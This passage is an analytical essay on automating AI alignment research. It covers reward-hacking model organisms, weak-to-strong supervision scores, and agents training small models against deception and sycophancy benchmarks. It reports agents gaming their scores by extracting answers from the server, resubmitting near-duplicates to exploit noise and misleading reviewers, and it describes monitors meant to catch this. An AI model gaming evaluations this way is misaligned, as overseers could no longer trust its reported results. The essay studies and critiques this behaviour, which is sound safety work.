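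Registering predictions in advance makes this kind of selection harder. In CoinRun, researchers could commit to treating a collection rate near the 55.50 per cent baseline as support for the worry, and a much higher rate as evidence against it. They could also fix the tests, the number of runs and when in training they will measure the model. Golechha and colleagues chose that point by hand for most runs, just after hacking peaked, but they could have set a rule for it in advance. Jose and Stastny's prediction failed, which is reassuring because it is hard to suspect them of tuning the experiment to confirm it.

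Registration can't make a planted flaw realistic. Golechha and colleagues try to ensure realism by looking for a plausible "training story", an account of how a real model could acquire the flaw. They also want these model organisms to take few resources to build, which can conflict with realism. Building the organisms in different ways helps show which results depend on a particular method. For instance, inoculation prompting worked for Jose and Stastny, but Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in their own models.

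Tests at several scales can show whether the pattern itself changes. Qi, Wright and colleagues (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, 2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. A developer could do something close to this by mistake. The model carried out unauthorized attacks in simulated security tests, while the checkpoint it was trained from never did.

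Yet the same model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and no misbehaviour was likely to earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage. The comparison with smaller models is rough because the tests differ, but hacking seems to have led to a narrower pursuit of reward than the 2025 experiment would suggest, so a prediction of general malice at this scale would probably have been wrong.

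### Testing a measure on known flaws

Model organisms can also show whether a measure works before researchers apply it to a model whose flaws they don't know. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) asks a version of the CoinRun question, which is whether a language model does what its users want or whatever it believes a grader will reward.

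They train two copies of a model on opposite sets of invented documents. The first copy learns that graders prefer one Python coding style and users prefer another, and the second learns the reverse. If the first copy uses the first style in 90 per cent of its programs and the second uses it in 20 per cent, the "grader gap" is 70 percentage points. A model that followed only users' preferences would have a negative gap.

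To validate the measure, the researchers trained three model organisms, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right authority each time. A model trained to reward hack had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. The gap also tended to grow across checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training.

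Jose and Stastny's results give some reason for caution about this measure, because it relies on synthetic documents to change beliefs. However, comparing two copies cancels the side effects they share, and the facts about coding style are mostly new to the model, which makes them easier to teach with this kind of training. The honesty tests are less straightforward, since a model probably already associates honesty with other things.

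### What AI agents can do

This research suits automation because many runs are small, variants are easy to generate and the researchers know which flaw they planted. A CoinRun agent took about 30 hours to train on one graphics processor. In the study by Chen and colleagues, AI agents trained their target models for about 30 minutes at a time. At that speed, an AI agent could repeat an experiment with other models, training recipes and prompts, as critics of hand-built flaws ask.

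An agent can also tune a toy model much faster than a person. Suppose it tries 20 constructions in which the predicted effect doesn't exist, and each has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to show it. The probability of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The agent should therefore report every construction it tried and repeat any success with new runs.

AI systems already do much of the work in these experiments. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, Claude models suggested and wrote the synthetic documents, played the auditor and judged the transcripts. Golechha and colleagues also relied heavily on Claude. They had to correct faults in the original misalignment tests, which sometimes counted gibberish or a misread question as misalignment. An agent generating hundreds of variants would repeat a fault like this in every one.

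Wang and colleagues used an AI investigator to look for biases they had planted in medical models, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women. Its success varied with how well these models had kept their general abilities and natural outputs. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released another model for such investigators to examine, which exploits biases in its reward system and conceals that it does so. In both projects, people chose the flaw, so they knew the right answer before the investigation began. An agent that designed the whole experiment would also have to decide which flaw represents the original worry and what result would count against that worry.

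## Scoring how well a weak model can supervise a strong one

In April 2026, Anthropic let AI agents run a research project from the first idea to the final result, but people had already decided what the project would measure. The underlying question was how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. For example, a developer might need to know whether a million lines of code written by such a system are safe to run. Supervision methods are hard to test directly on this problem because the testers can't tell whether the system's answers are right.

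### Replacing people with a small model

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, made the question measurable by replacing the people with a small model. Each of their experiments has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then use it to label new examples. It makes mistakes, so it serves as the weak supervisor.
2. Train a large model on those labels.
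3. Train a second copy of the large model on correct answers. Its performance is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model could do if it used everything it knows.

The researchers test all three models on questions with known answers and calculate the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (trained strong model − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak supervisor).

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60 per cent of the questions right, the ceiling is 80 per cent, and the strong model trained on the weak labels gets 75 per cent. The PGR is (75 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.75. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its supervisor, and a score of 1 means the supervisor's mistakes did not lower the strong model's accuracy. A strong model that got 58 per cent would score −0.1.

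Because PGR is a ratio, the same score can correspond to very different improvements. If the supervisor's accuracy is 78 per cent and the ceiling is 80, a model at 79.5 per cent also scores 0.75, although it gained only 1.5 points. A narrow gap between supervisor and ceiling also makes the score noisy. On a test of 1,000 questions, an accuracy of about 80 per cent has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points. An error of that size in the trained model's accuracy changes the PGR by about 0.06 if the gap is 20 points, but by about 0.6 if the gap is 2 points.

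Burns and colleagues argue that a strong model can do better than its weak supervisor because it has already learned most of what it needs from its general training, and the labels only have to show it which task to do. But the model could instead learn to predict the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, in which case the PGR would be 0. These two outcomes are the truthful model and the label-predicting model from the honesty problem, and PGR measures where a trained model falls between them.

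The results depended on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, a model of GPT-4's size typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a much older model. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, and for a given supervisor it fell as the student grew. On the task closest to how developers align their models, predicting which of several ChatGPT replies people prefer, the students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap.

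Burns and colleagues improved on this, though no method worked on every kind of task. One method rewarded the large model during training for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. Using a chain of models, each training a slightly larger one, helped on the chess puzzles but did little for the language tasks and nothing for ChatGPT replies.

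Longer training often made the student perform worse. When the gap between the models was large, the student improved at first, then began copying its supervisor's mistakes before it had seen all the examples once. Stopping at the best moment added about 15 points of PGR on the language tasks. Burns and colleagues call this cheating, because finding the best moment requires the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports the finding with theory. It derives limits on the strong model's error and concludes that the weak model must be fairly accurate and that the strong model should not train on the weak model's labels for too long.

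### Nine agents and one score

For the April 2026 experiment, Wen and colleagues chose two open models. The weak supervisor, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, has half a billion parameters, and the strong model, Qwen3-4B-Base, has four billion. The two differ a lot in ability, but the small one does better than guessing, and a training run takes less than two hours.

The researchers prepared three tasks, each with two possible answers: judging which of two chat replies is better, whether a solution to a math problem is correct, and whether a program is correct. Each task had one test set that resembled the training data and another that was harder or came from a different source. The agents worked on the chat task because it was the hardest to game, and the researchers kept the other two to test what the agents found.

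To provide a baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published approaches. These were training on all the weak labels, training only on the ones the supervisor was confident about, getting answers from the strong model without labels, and training the strong model to write critiques that help the supervisor. The best PGR they achieved on the chat task was 0.23.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had an isolated workspace and the code for the baselines. The agents posted findings to a shared forum, exchanged code through a common store, and could send predictions to the scoring server any number of times. After five more days and 800 agent-hours, they reached a PGR of 0.97. Computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

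The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human researchers. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The researchers were also tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Even so, if a human researcher costs $150 an hour, 800 hours of human work would cost $120,000.

People also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as trying interpretability tools or changing the weight of different training examples. Agents without these directions soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human baseline. In *Import AI 454*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark counts the use of human directions as a caveat, and thinks the real question is when agents will be able to propose good directions themselves.

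More detailed guidance made the results worse. In preliminary runs, agents with a fixed sequence of steps rushed into full experiments, while agents without one first ran a small test of the underlying assumption. A long list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance didn't help either, because many of them sounded principled but failed.

### What the agents found

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail:

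| Method | How it works | PGR on the chat task |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency search with evolutionary refinement | Finds a pattern in the strong model's internal activations that seems to track the truth, favours weak labels that agree with it, then adjusts the model until its preferences are confident and don't depend on the order of the two replies | 0.93 |
| EM posterior | Estimates how often the weak supervisor errs on different kinds of example, and corrects its labels using the strong model's own opinion | 0.78 |
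| Overlap density | Keeps the half of the examples whose weak labels fit best with the way the strong model groups similar examples | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | Trains on the supervisor's most confident labels first, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Softens the labels of examples from which the strong model learns little | 0.62 |

Every method except the MDL curriculum uses how the strong model responds to the data to decide which weak labels to trust. Wen and colleagues consider most of the ideas simple and intuitive, but call overlap density alien. They had expected several of these directions to fail. The methods grew more complicated early in the experiment, then stopped growing more complicated while the score kept rising. This is mildly reassuring, because a method that combined twenty tricks would be more likely to fit only one dataset.

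The agents also found ways to raise the score that had nothing to do with supervision. They extracted answers from the server, ran the programs they were supposed to judge, and worked out which language model had written each program and which models tended to be right. In an extreme case, an agent repeatedly used the model from its luckiest random start to train the next generation.

Luck can raise a score considerably in this way. If the random start alone moves the measured PGR by about 0.05 in a typical run, the best of 100 equally good runs will score about 0.125 above their average. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified entries that gamed the tasks, but milder forms of selection are harder to remove. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that, with unlimited submissions, their test set was in effect a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. The 0.97 is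 therefore probably a little too high, and results on data not used in the search are a better guide.

### Transfer to other tasks and to Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to the mathematics and coding tasks. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still about twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but hurt performance on coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's answers before any training on the task, which were much worse for coding.

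The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpful replies. The best configuration improved the evaluation score by 0.5 points, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

Accounts differ about which method the production trial tested. Anthropic's announcement calls it the agents' most effective one, and the press repeated this, including The Decoder in *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. But Wen and colleagues' technical report identifies it as the EM posterior, which had scored 0.78 on the chat task. If the technical report is right, the trial didn't test the method that scored 0.97, so the trial's failure is weaker evidence against the agents' best work than the headlines imply, though it isn't evidence for that work either.

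The method needs the untrained model's preference between the two replies. Wen and colleagues got this by making the model choose A or B in a single step, but the resulting preferences were too weak to correct any labels. They suspect this was the wrong way to ask, and letting the model reason before it chose might have worked better.

This explanation is plausible and resembles what went wrong on the coding task. Both methods rely on the strong model's untrained judgement, so they fail where that judgement is poor or hard to extract. Tests with correct answers revealed both failures, but a developer who used these methods on questions nobody can answer would have no such test.

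A high PGR can also conceal a problem that has little to do with weak supervision. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trains models to predict preferences on one dataset and tests them on another. ANCHOR, the best method in the comparison, slightly exceeds the ceiling on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, it falls 5.45 points short of a strong model trained on correct labels from the new dataset. The weak labels account for only 0.23 points of this shortfall. Even perfect labels from the original dataset would not have recovered the other 5.22. Comparing ANCHOR only with a strong model trained on the original dataset would make the problem look almost solved.

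### What the analogy leaves out

Human mistakes differ from a small model's and may be easier for a strong model to copy. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so a very capable one should be good at predicting what people will say, including when they are wrong. The strong models in these experiments had no comparable practice at predicting a particular small model. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though they were trained to copy its labels. A student in these experiments can still learn to predict its supervisor's labels instead of the correct answers, but doing so is harder than it would be with human supervisors, so the PGR is probably higher than it would be with them.

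Burns and colleagues ran early tests with artificial mistakes, and the student models did better when the mistakes were hard to imitate. They also suggest having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest models, which would be a more direct check. Wen and colleagues also used a small model, so their experiment has the same gap.

The strong models may also have an unfair advantage, because their training data probably includes human discussions of questions much like those in the test, with good answers. Nobody has written down the answers that only a superhuman system could know, and these may be harder to draw out of a model. Burns and colleagues partly addressed this by using AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise newer image models that had been pretrained without labels. The newer models still did much better than AlexNet, so leaked answers can't fully explain why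 strong models outperform their weak supervisors.

The largest difference from the original problem is access to ground truth, meaning the correct answers. Every term in the formula for PGR is a score against correct answers, and the ceiling also requires training on them. For the original problem, nobody can calculate any of the three terms. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they also admit that they checked against correct answers many times while developing their methods. They guarded against the effects of this checking by setting aside GPT-4 and about half the language tasks. Wen and colleagues' agents depended on correct answers even more, because the score guided every step of their search.

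In the task with ChatGPT replies, human preferences count as the correct answers, so the people who would be the weak supervisors in the original problem provide the ground truth in the experiment. This helps explain why Leike disagrees with Chen and colleagues about how checkable scalable oversight is. PGR measures how well a method works on questions where somebody knows the answers, and extending that result to questions where nobody does requires a further argument.

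*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that the argument will be easy. It tests methods for drawing answers out of a model without reliable labels, under three conditions that real tasks are likely to have:

- Some feature other than truth stands out in the data, so a method may pick up that feature instead.
- The training set contains many more examples of one answer than the other.
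- Some questions have no answer that the model could know, such as normative ones.

All the prompting and probing methods did worse in the first condition, and some did worse in the second. They were often overconfident in the third. Combining several methods helped only partly. Wen and colleagues had made their coding task fairer by balancing correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so that a model couldn't guess whether a program was correct from its difficulty alone. A developer can't do this when the correct labels are unknown.

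PGR is also an average, so a model can score well and still fail on the cases that matter most. In the earlier example, a model with a PGR of 0.97 would answer 79.4 per cent of the questions correctly, or six fewer per thousand than the ceiling. If its supervisor's mistakes were scattered at random, six more errors might not matter much. But if all six were programs with a deliberate weakness that the supervisor couldn't see, the model would have failed at the task the developer needed it for.

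### Is evaluation the new bottleneck?

The April experiment is fairly good evidence for Wen and colleagues' view that the bottleneck is moving to the design of evaluations. The agents more than quadrupled the human score in five days, but only a further round of tests showed how much of the improvement carried over. The researchers also argue that a large and varied supply of ideas may substitute for research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying. This argument is less convincing while people have to provide the variety.

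The code and data are public, but no independent replication seems to have appeared. The closest evidence is in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, where Arcadia Impact analysed its own automated projects. In each project, four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred results to a shared leaderboard.

One project aimed to teach a model new combinations of concepts without making it incoherent. The score rose steadily and the researcher thought the run had gone well, but a closer look showed that one agent had decided the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row to exploit that noise. In another project, agents had to gather evidence for a blog post that an AI judge would score. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because the agents kept resubmitting it in the hope of scoring higher by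 chance. When the researchers told them to do better science, they mostly went back to trying to raise the score.

Limiting the agents' attempts may not fix this. A reader of the Arcadia study described letting Claude make 20 submissions on an image-processing problem and telling it that only a separate, hidden test would count. The last 13 submissions still differed mainly in their random seeds.

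Good evaluations are also hard to mass-produce. *RSI-Forge* (2026) describes an automated process for turning published papers into research tasks that agents can attempt and a program can score. Most of the accepted tasks first needed repairs, often because the instructions were wrong or the checks could miss failures. Reviewers gave the tasks lower marks for fidelity to the original paper and for leaving room to improve, and automated judges did not agree with the reviewers. *RSI-Forge* warns that beating a baseline on such a task is not the same as advancing the original problem, a caution that also applies to PGR.

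"Designing evaluations" covers two different jobs. One is to prevent agents from reading the answers or raising their scores through noise, which is largely engineering. The other is to choose a stand-in for the real problem and work out what it leaves out, as Burns and colleagues did in 2023 when they used a small model in place of people. This second job is closer to what Africa calls formalization, and the April experiment doesn't show that agents can do it, because they received PGR ready-made. Anthropic chose the problem partly in the hope that a general solution would help with problems that are harder to check.

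Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to invent their own measures eventually, and worry that a flaw in one would spread to all the research that relies on it. Something similar happened on a small scale in Arcadia's third project. Agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so that later training wouldn't remove it, but the official score reached its maximum almost at once. The agents then built harder tests, used them to improve their methods, and produced what Arcadia considers by far its most successful run. A second run went much the same way. But the agents' descriptions of their work became harder to understand as the project went on, so the researchers had trouble verifying the run they considered most successful.

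## Training against existing benchmarks of misbehaviour

Researchers can use existing public benchmarks instead of inventing a score or letting agents invent one. These benchmarks cover deception, sycophancy and many other kinds of misbehaviour, and each has its own definition, test cases and marking rule. AI agents can then search for training methods that improve the scores. Chen and colleagues took this approach in August 2026. They considered it comparatively safe to automate because evaluations chosen in advance determine whether a method works, which leaves less room for the errors in human judgement that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

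Anyone who trains against a benchmark also adopts its builders' definition of the misbehaviour, along with the cases they left out.

### What one benchmark counts as deception

Chen and colleagues took their deception score from MASK, which Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The MASK Benchmark*. Many earlier honesty tests measured accuracy instead, so a model could look dishonest just because it was wrong. MASK separates honesty from accuracy by first measuring what the model believes.

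According to Scale Labs, part of a company that helped build MASK, each test case contains a factual proposition, the correct answer, a prompt that pressures the model, and three neutral prompts that reveal the model's belief. The model lies if its answer under pressure contradicts that belief. For example, a model may normally say that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but say Sydney to a user who offers $200 for the answer they want to hear. If the model believed the answer was Sydney, it would be mistaken rather than lying.

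A model can lie less by evading questions instead of answering them truthfully. Suppose a model lies in 40 of 100 cases, tells the truth in 30 and evades the other 30. Training it to evade all 100 would reduce its lying rate from 40 per cent to zero, but its rate of telling the truth would also fall, from 30 per cent to zero. In a comment on the forum version of *The MASK Benchmark*, one of its developers defends scoring full evasion as 0 per cent lying, but acknowledges that MASK also classifies lies of omission as evasion. Lies of omission can still manipulate what a user believes.

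The announcement of *The MASK Benchmark* also excludes factual mistakes, harmless social lies and games in which players expect deception. Most of these exclusions are sensible, but leaving out omission is a serious gap. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a survey of deception benchmarks, distinguishes fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion (roughly, misleading someone through phrasing), and MASK mainly covers fabrication.

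Other researchers define deception and lying differently. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) tests for active and passive deception in software engineering when the model is offered a reward, when it is under pressure, and when it has no inducement. In its work on honesty training, Anthropic defines a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, but notes that lying in the everyday sense typically involves an intention to deceive.

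Chen and colleagues used only three of MASK's six kinds of test, which cover known facts, continuing a draft that contains falsehoods, and writing disinformation on request. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the kinds they left out, which include inventing statistics and doubling down on an earlier falsehood. A developer worried about an AI agent that covers up its own mistakes would probably most want the test for doubling down.

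### How the agents searched

For each of ten failures, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel, after four agents running a smaller Claude model had surveyed the literature. Each copy repeated the following steps for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving:

1. Read the survey, the leaderboard and the other agents' findings, then choose a method.
2. Write a short paper that explains the method and why it should work. The paper can't change once results arrive.
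3. Submit the code for review by AI monitors.
4. Train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. Send the trained model to a separate evaluator and post the scores.

The agents couldn't write the training answers themselves or get them from a more capable model, so the gains couldn't come from copying Claude. They also submitted a trained model rather than a list of predictions, so they couldn't extract answers from the scores the way agents had in April.

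The target models had between 2 and 7 billion parameters. For each failure, the researchers chose one that did badly enough on the benchmarks to have room to improve. They then measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method covered:

gap closed = (trained score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score).

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1 has closed half the gap to full marks. Unlike PGR, this measure doesn't require a second model trained on correct answers, because the ceiling is the benchmark's maximum score.

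Each failure had three to five benchmarks, or separate parts of one, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gaps they closed. With three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the product of the three shares. If a method closes 80, 40 and 10 per cent, the ordinary average is 43 per cent but the geometric mean is 32. A method that fails to improve one benchmark gets an overall score of zero, so an agent can't succeed by working only on the easiest test.

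An earlier version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports what share of the gap the best method closed for each failure.

| Failure | Behaviour the benchmarks penalise | Gap closed | Separate test of generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | Choices between reward and ethics in text adventures |
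| Deception | Stating under pressure what the model knows to be false | 82% | Different incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data or tool output | 79% | An agent that uses tools |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | 67% | An unfamiliar family of disguises |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | 60% | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
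| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information inappropriately | 57% | Cases under a different regulation |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% | New games |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source doesn't support | 40% | Checking summaries for consistency |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% | Science questions |
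| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief | 26% | Pushback over several turns |

These figures don't show which failures are closest to being solved, since the models and tests differ from row to row. The average can also hide large differences within a row. For sycophancy, the best method closed about 68 per cent of the gap on a test of feedback and 33 per cent on a test of personal advice. Given the average, it must have closed less than 10 per cent on the third test.

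The search's winning method for deception trains the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives to a neutral question. It also uses pairs of passages that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one. The model has to correct the false statement and continue normally after the true one. Without such pairs, it might learn to contradict whatever a user adds to a question.

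Most of the methods were variations on published techniques. For example, 98 per cent of those for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For sycophancy, at least, the way the model learned mattered more than the data. When the researchers allowed only ordinary training on example answers, agents that could use any data they liked closed 4.5 per cent of the gap. Letting them also train the model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself raised this to 18.7 per cent.

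### Whether the gains survived other tests

Each failure had a held-out benchmark, which had to test the same mechanism as the other benchmarks in a different setting. The agents never saw this benchmark and had no permission to read its data. On all ten held-out benchmarks, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model.

Using several benchmarks seems essential. In one trial, agents trying to prevent prompt injection saw the score for only one benchmark. They closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0 per cent on a second, and on a third the model got worse. The researchers then repeated the trial with three teams working on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark. All three teams raised their scores on their own benchmarks, but the average change on the tests they hadn't seen was close to zero.

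For the remaining tests, Chen and colleagues chose the leading method that did best on the held-out benchmark. They applied that method to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger than the original target, and the gains persisted. The largest had about 14 billion parameters, which is still small.

The researchers also tested the models with Petri, an open-source automated auditing tool whose auditor invents its own scenarios. A judge rates the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Because they hadn't used Petri to select methods in these experiments, it was a more independent test than the held-out benchmark. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure, in audits of one, three and five turns.

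The improvement varied a lot. In three-turn audits for prompt injection, the average rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1, about 86 per cent of the way to the best possible rating. For deception it fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28 per cent of the way, even though the same method had closed 82 per cent of the benchmark gap. The measures aren't directly comparable, because one bad reply is enough to give a whole Petri conversation a bad rating. Still, a developer who saw only the benchmark result would probably overestimate the model's honesty.

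For both failures, methods in the middle of the leaderboard did nearly as well under Petri as the winners. The agents may have reached the limit of what can be learned from these benchmarks, or of what such small models can learn in 30 minutes, or the returns may be diminishing. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each failure, and say they can't tell these explanations apart.

### Side effects and cheating

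Training a model not to misbehave can make it less useful, so the evaluator also tested general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. It disqualified a method only if the trained model's 95 per cent confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a score has to drop by more than roughly 11 to 13 points for the method to be disqualified.

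Instruction-following got worse for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, including deception and jailbreaks. The evaluator accepted all ten methods. The current edition says the methods "largely" preserve general capability, which is fairer than the earlier claim that they preserve it.

A model can also look safer by refusing more requests. Chen and colleagues ran two further searches on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, using Petri to score ten kinds of harm together. They rejected any version that refused significantly more harmless requests than the original. On the smaller model, the best accepted version scored 21.6, while a rejected one scored 48.0. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 failed the refusal check. Without that check, the search would have produced a much higher-scoring but less helpful model.

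The monitors reviewed every method before training. One, also a copy of Opus 4.8, checked the code for benchmark data and for answers taken from a more capable model. Another compared the code with the short paper and rejected the method if they differed materially or the paper omitted an important detail. After each run, another monitor searched the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, for cheating.

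The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 transcripts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer, with some transcripts in more than one group. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

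The true rate could be higher, since the monitors can miss some cheating. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* is cautiously optimistic that the monitors caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

*Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by researchers at Arcadia, describes another way to look for gaming. The researchers copy an agent's conversation during the run and, in the copy, ask the agent what it is trying to do and whether it would act differently without a competition. One agent replied that it would have stopped resubmitting much earlier, but continued because the final ranking used its best score. An agent could lie in such an interview, but this answer identifies a fault in the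 rules that developers can fix.

### Comparing agents with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, all of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The participants had up to eight hours for each idea and followed the same rules as the agents. The team implemented their proposals and trained each one three times. The ideas covered seven failures, and on all seven the agents' best method did better than the best human idea. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

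But the people had to submit a complete plan without running it and never saw a score, whereas the agents could try a method, see which benchmark it failed on and change it, about 150 times per failure. Anthropic reports that on deception the winning methods from several agent searches closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, while six human ideas, each tried once, closed an average of 20 per cent. The agents' best method performed only 20 per cent better than the best human idea.

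The scoring also put untested plans at a disadvantage, because an idea scored zero if it failed a capability check or left even one benchmark unimproved. An agent could fix either problem in the next round. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability checks scored above zero, so the agents could win with a modest result.

For deception, the best human idea and the agents' winning method both centred on training the model towards its own honest answers, and differed mainly in the refinements. This suggests that the agents' advantage came from testing rather than from better initial ideas, although one example can't establish that. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison of people and agents, and suggest that people could refine the methods that agents find. They note that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better, with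 more time and stronger incentives.

Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, excluding graphics processors, whereas eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. A fairer comparison would let agents and researchers run experiments with the same computing budget.

### A production model

The main experiments used a capable agent to train much weaker models. If developers want AI systems to align their successors, the agent will have to work on a model more capable than itself. Chen and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Opus 4.8, which scored slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on an index of general capability (158 against 156). This version had already received some training relevant to alignment, but not most of Anthropic's usual programme.

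Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65 per cent of the measured gap. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72 per cent after the full programme. Sonnet 5's best solution used about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public datasets. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

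This is an impressive result for so little data, but the efficiency figure compares training against ten specified failures with a programme that presumably has many other purposes. Petri was also not an independent test, because the search used its scores to guide more than 50 attempts. The 65 per cent comes from the best of these, so some of it may be luck or a close fit to Petri. The researchers did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer would need to know before relying on them.

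### Failures without a benchmark

The study's title no longer includes the word "reliably" and now claims only that automated researchers can mitigate "well-characterized" alignment failures. In the version on Anthropic's research blog, Chen and colleagues wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a method works. The current version refers instead to evaluations specified in advance. This is more accurate, because people wrote the benchmarks and AI judges mark many of the answers, and both are fallible.

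More testing of the same kind may not reveal a mistake in the original definition. The researchers chose held-out benchmarks that tested the same mechanism, and told Petri's auditor to invent new situations that would draw out the behaviour the benchmarks measure. This is a good way to check whether a method has only fitted familiar questions. But if the definition of deception leaves out misleading silence, an auditor using that definition has no reason to look for it.

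A reader commenting on Bowkis and colleagues makes a similar point with an example from aviation. Aircraft flew into the ground while their autopilots did exactly what the specification required. Checking the autopilots against the specification more carefully would not have helped. It took human factors specialists from outside the engineering teams to describe how pilots lose track of what the automation is doing.

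Some failures have no benchmark. They may be new, too rare to appear in a few hundred test cases, or visible only when an agent works for several days. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the failures of the next generation of models from those of earlier generations, and developing better estimates of very small risks. They also propose a system that would turn a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. That could shorten the time between noticing a problem and training against it, but someone would first have to recognise the behaviour in those transcripts as a failure.

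## Splitting a judgement into parts that can be checked

A developer whose worry has no benchmark, or whose benchmarks disagree, still has to reach a judgement. Decomposition splits it into smaller claims that people or programs can check more easily. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes an early version called factored cognition, in which a person divides a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. The procedure has four steps:

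1. State the judgement and the decision that depends on it.
2. Split it into claims that would together establish it.
3. Assign a checker to each claim.
4. Recombine the answers.

Suppose a developer pressures a model to lie in 200 conversations, and the model tells the truth in 190 of them. The judgement is whether this shows that the model is honest enough for its reports to replace human review of programs.

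| Claim | Possible checker | Crisp or fuzzy? |
|---|---|---|
| The score is right | Another team reruns the code and marks a sample of answers | Crisp |
| The model knew the true answers | Neutral questions about the same facts | Mostly crisp, if consistent answers count as knowledge |
| The model didn't recognise the test | A search of its reasoning, and a rerun with the test disguised | Fuzzy, because a model could recognise a test without mentioning it |
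| The marking rule catches misleading answers as well as false ones | Outsiders look for misleading answers that the rule accepts | Fuzzy |
| Honesty in these conversations carries over to reports on programs | Experts compare the two situations | Fuzzy |

The judgement depends on all five claims being true. Suppose the developer is 95 per cent sure of each of the first four but only 60 per cent sure of the last. If the doubts are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.95⁴ × 0.6, or about 49 per cent. If the first four can be false only when the last one is, the probability is 60 per cent, and if no two can be false together, it is 40 per cent. So the developer needs to know how the doubts are related as well as how large they are.

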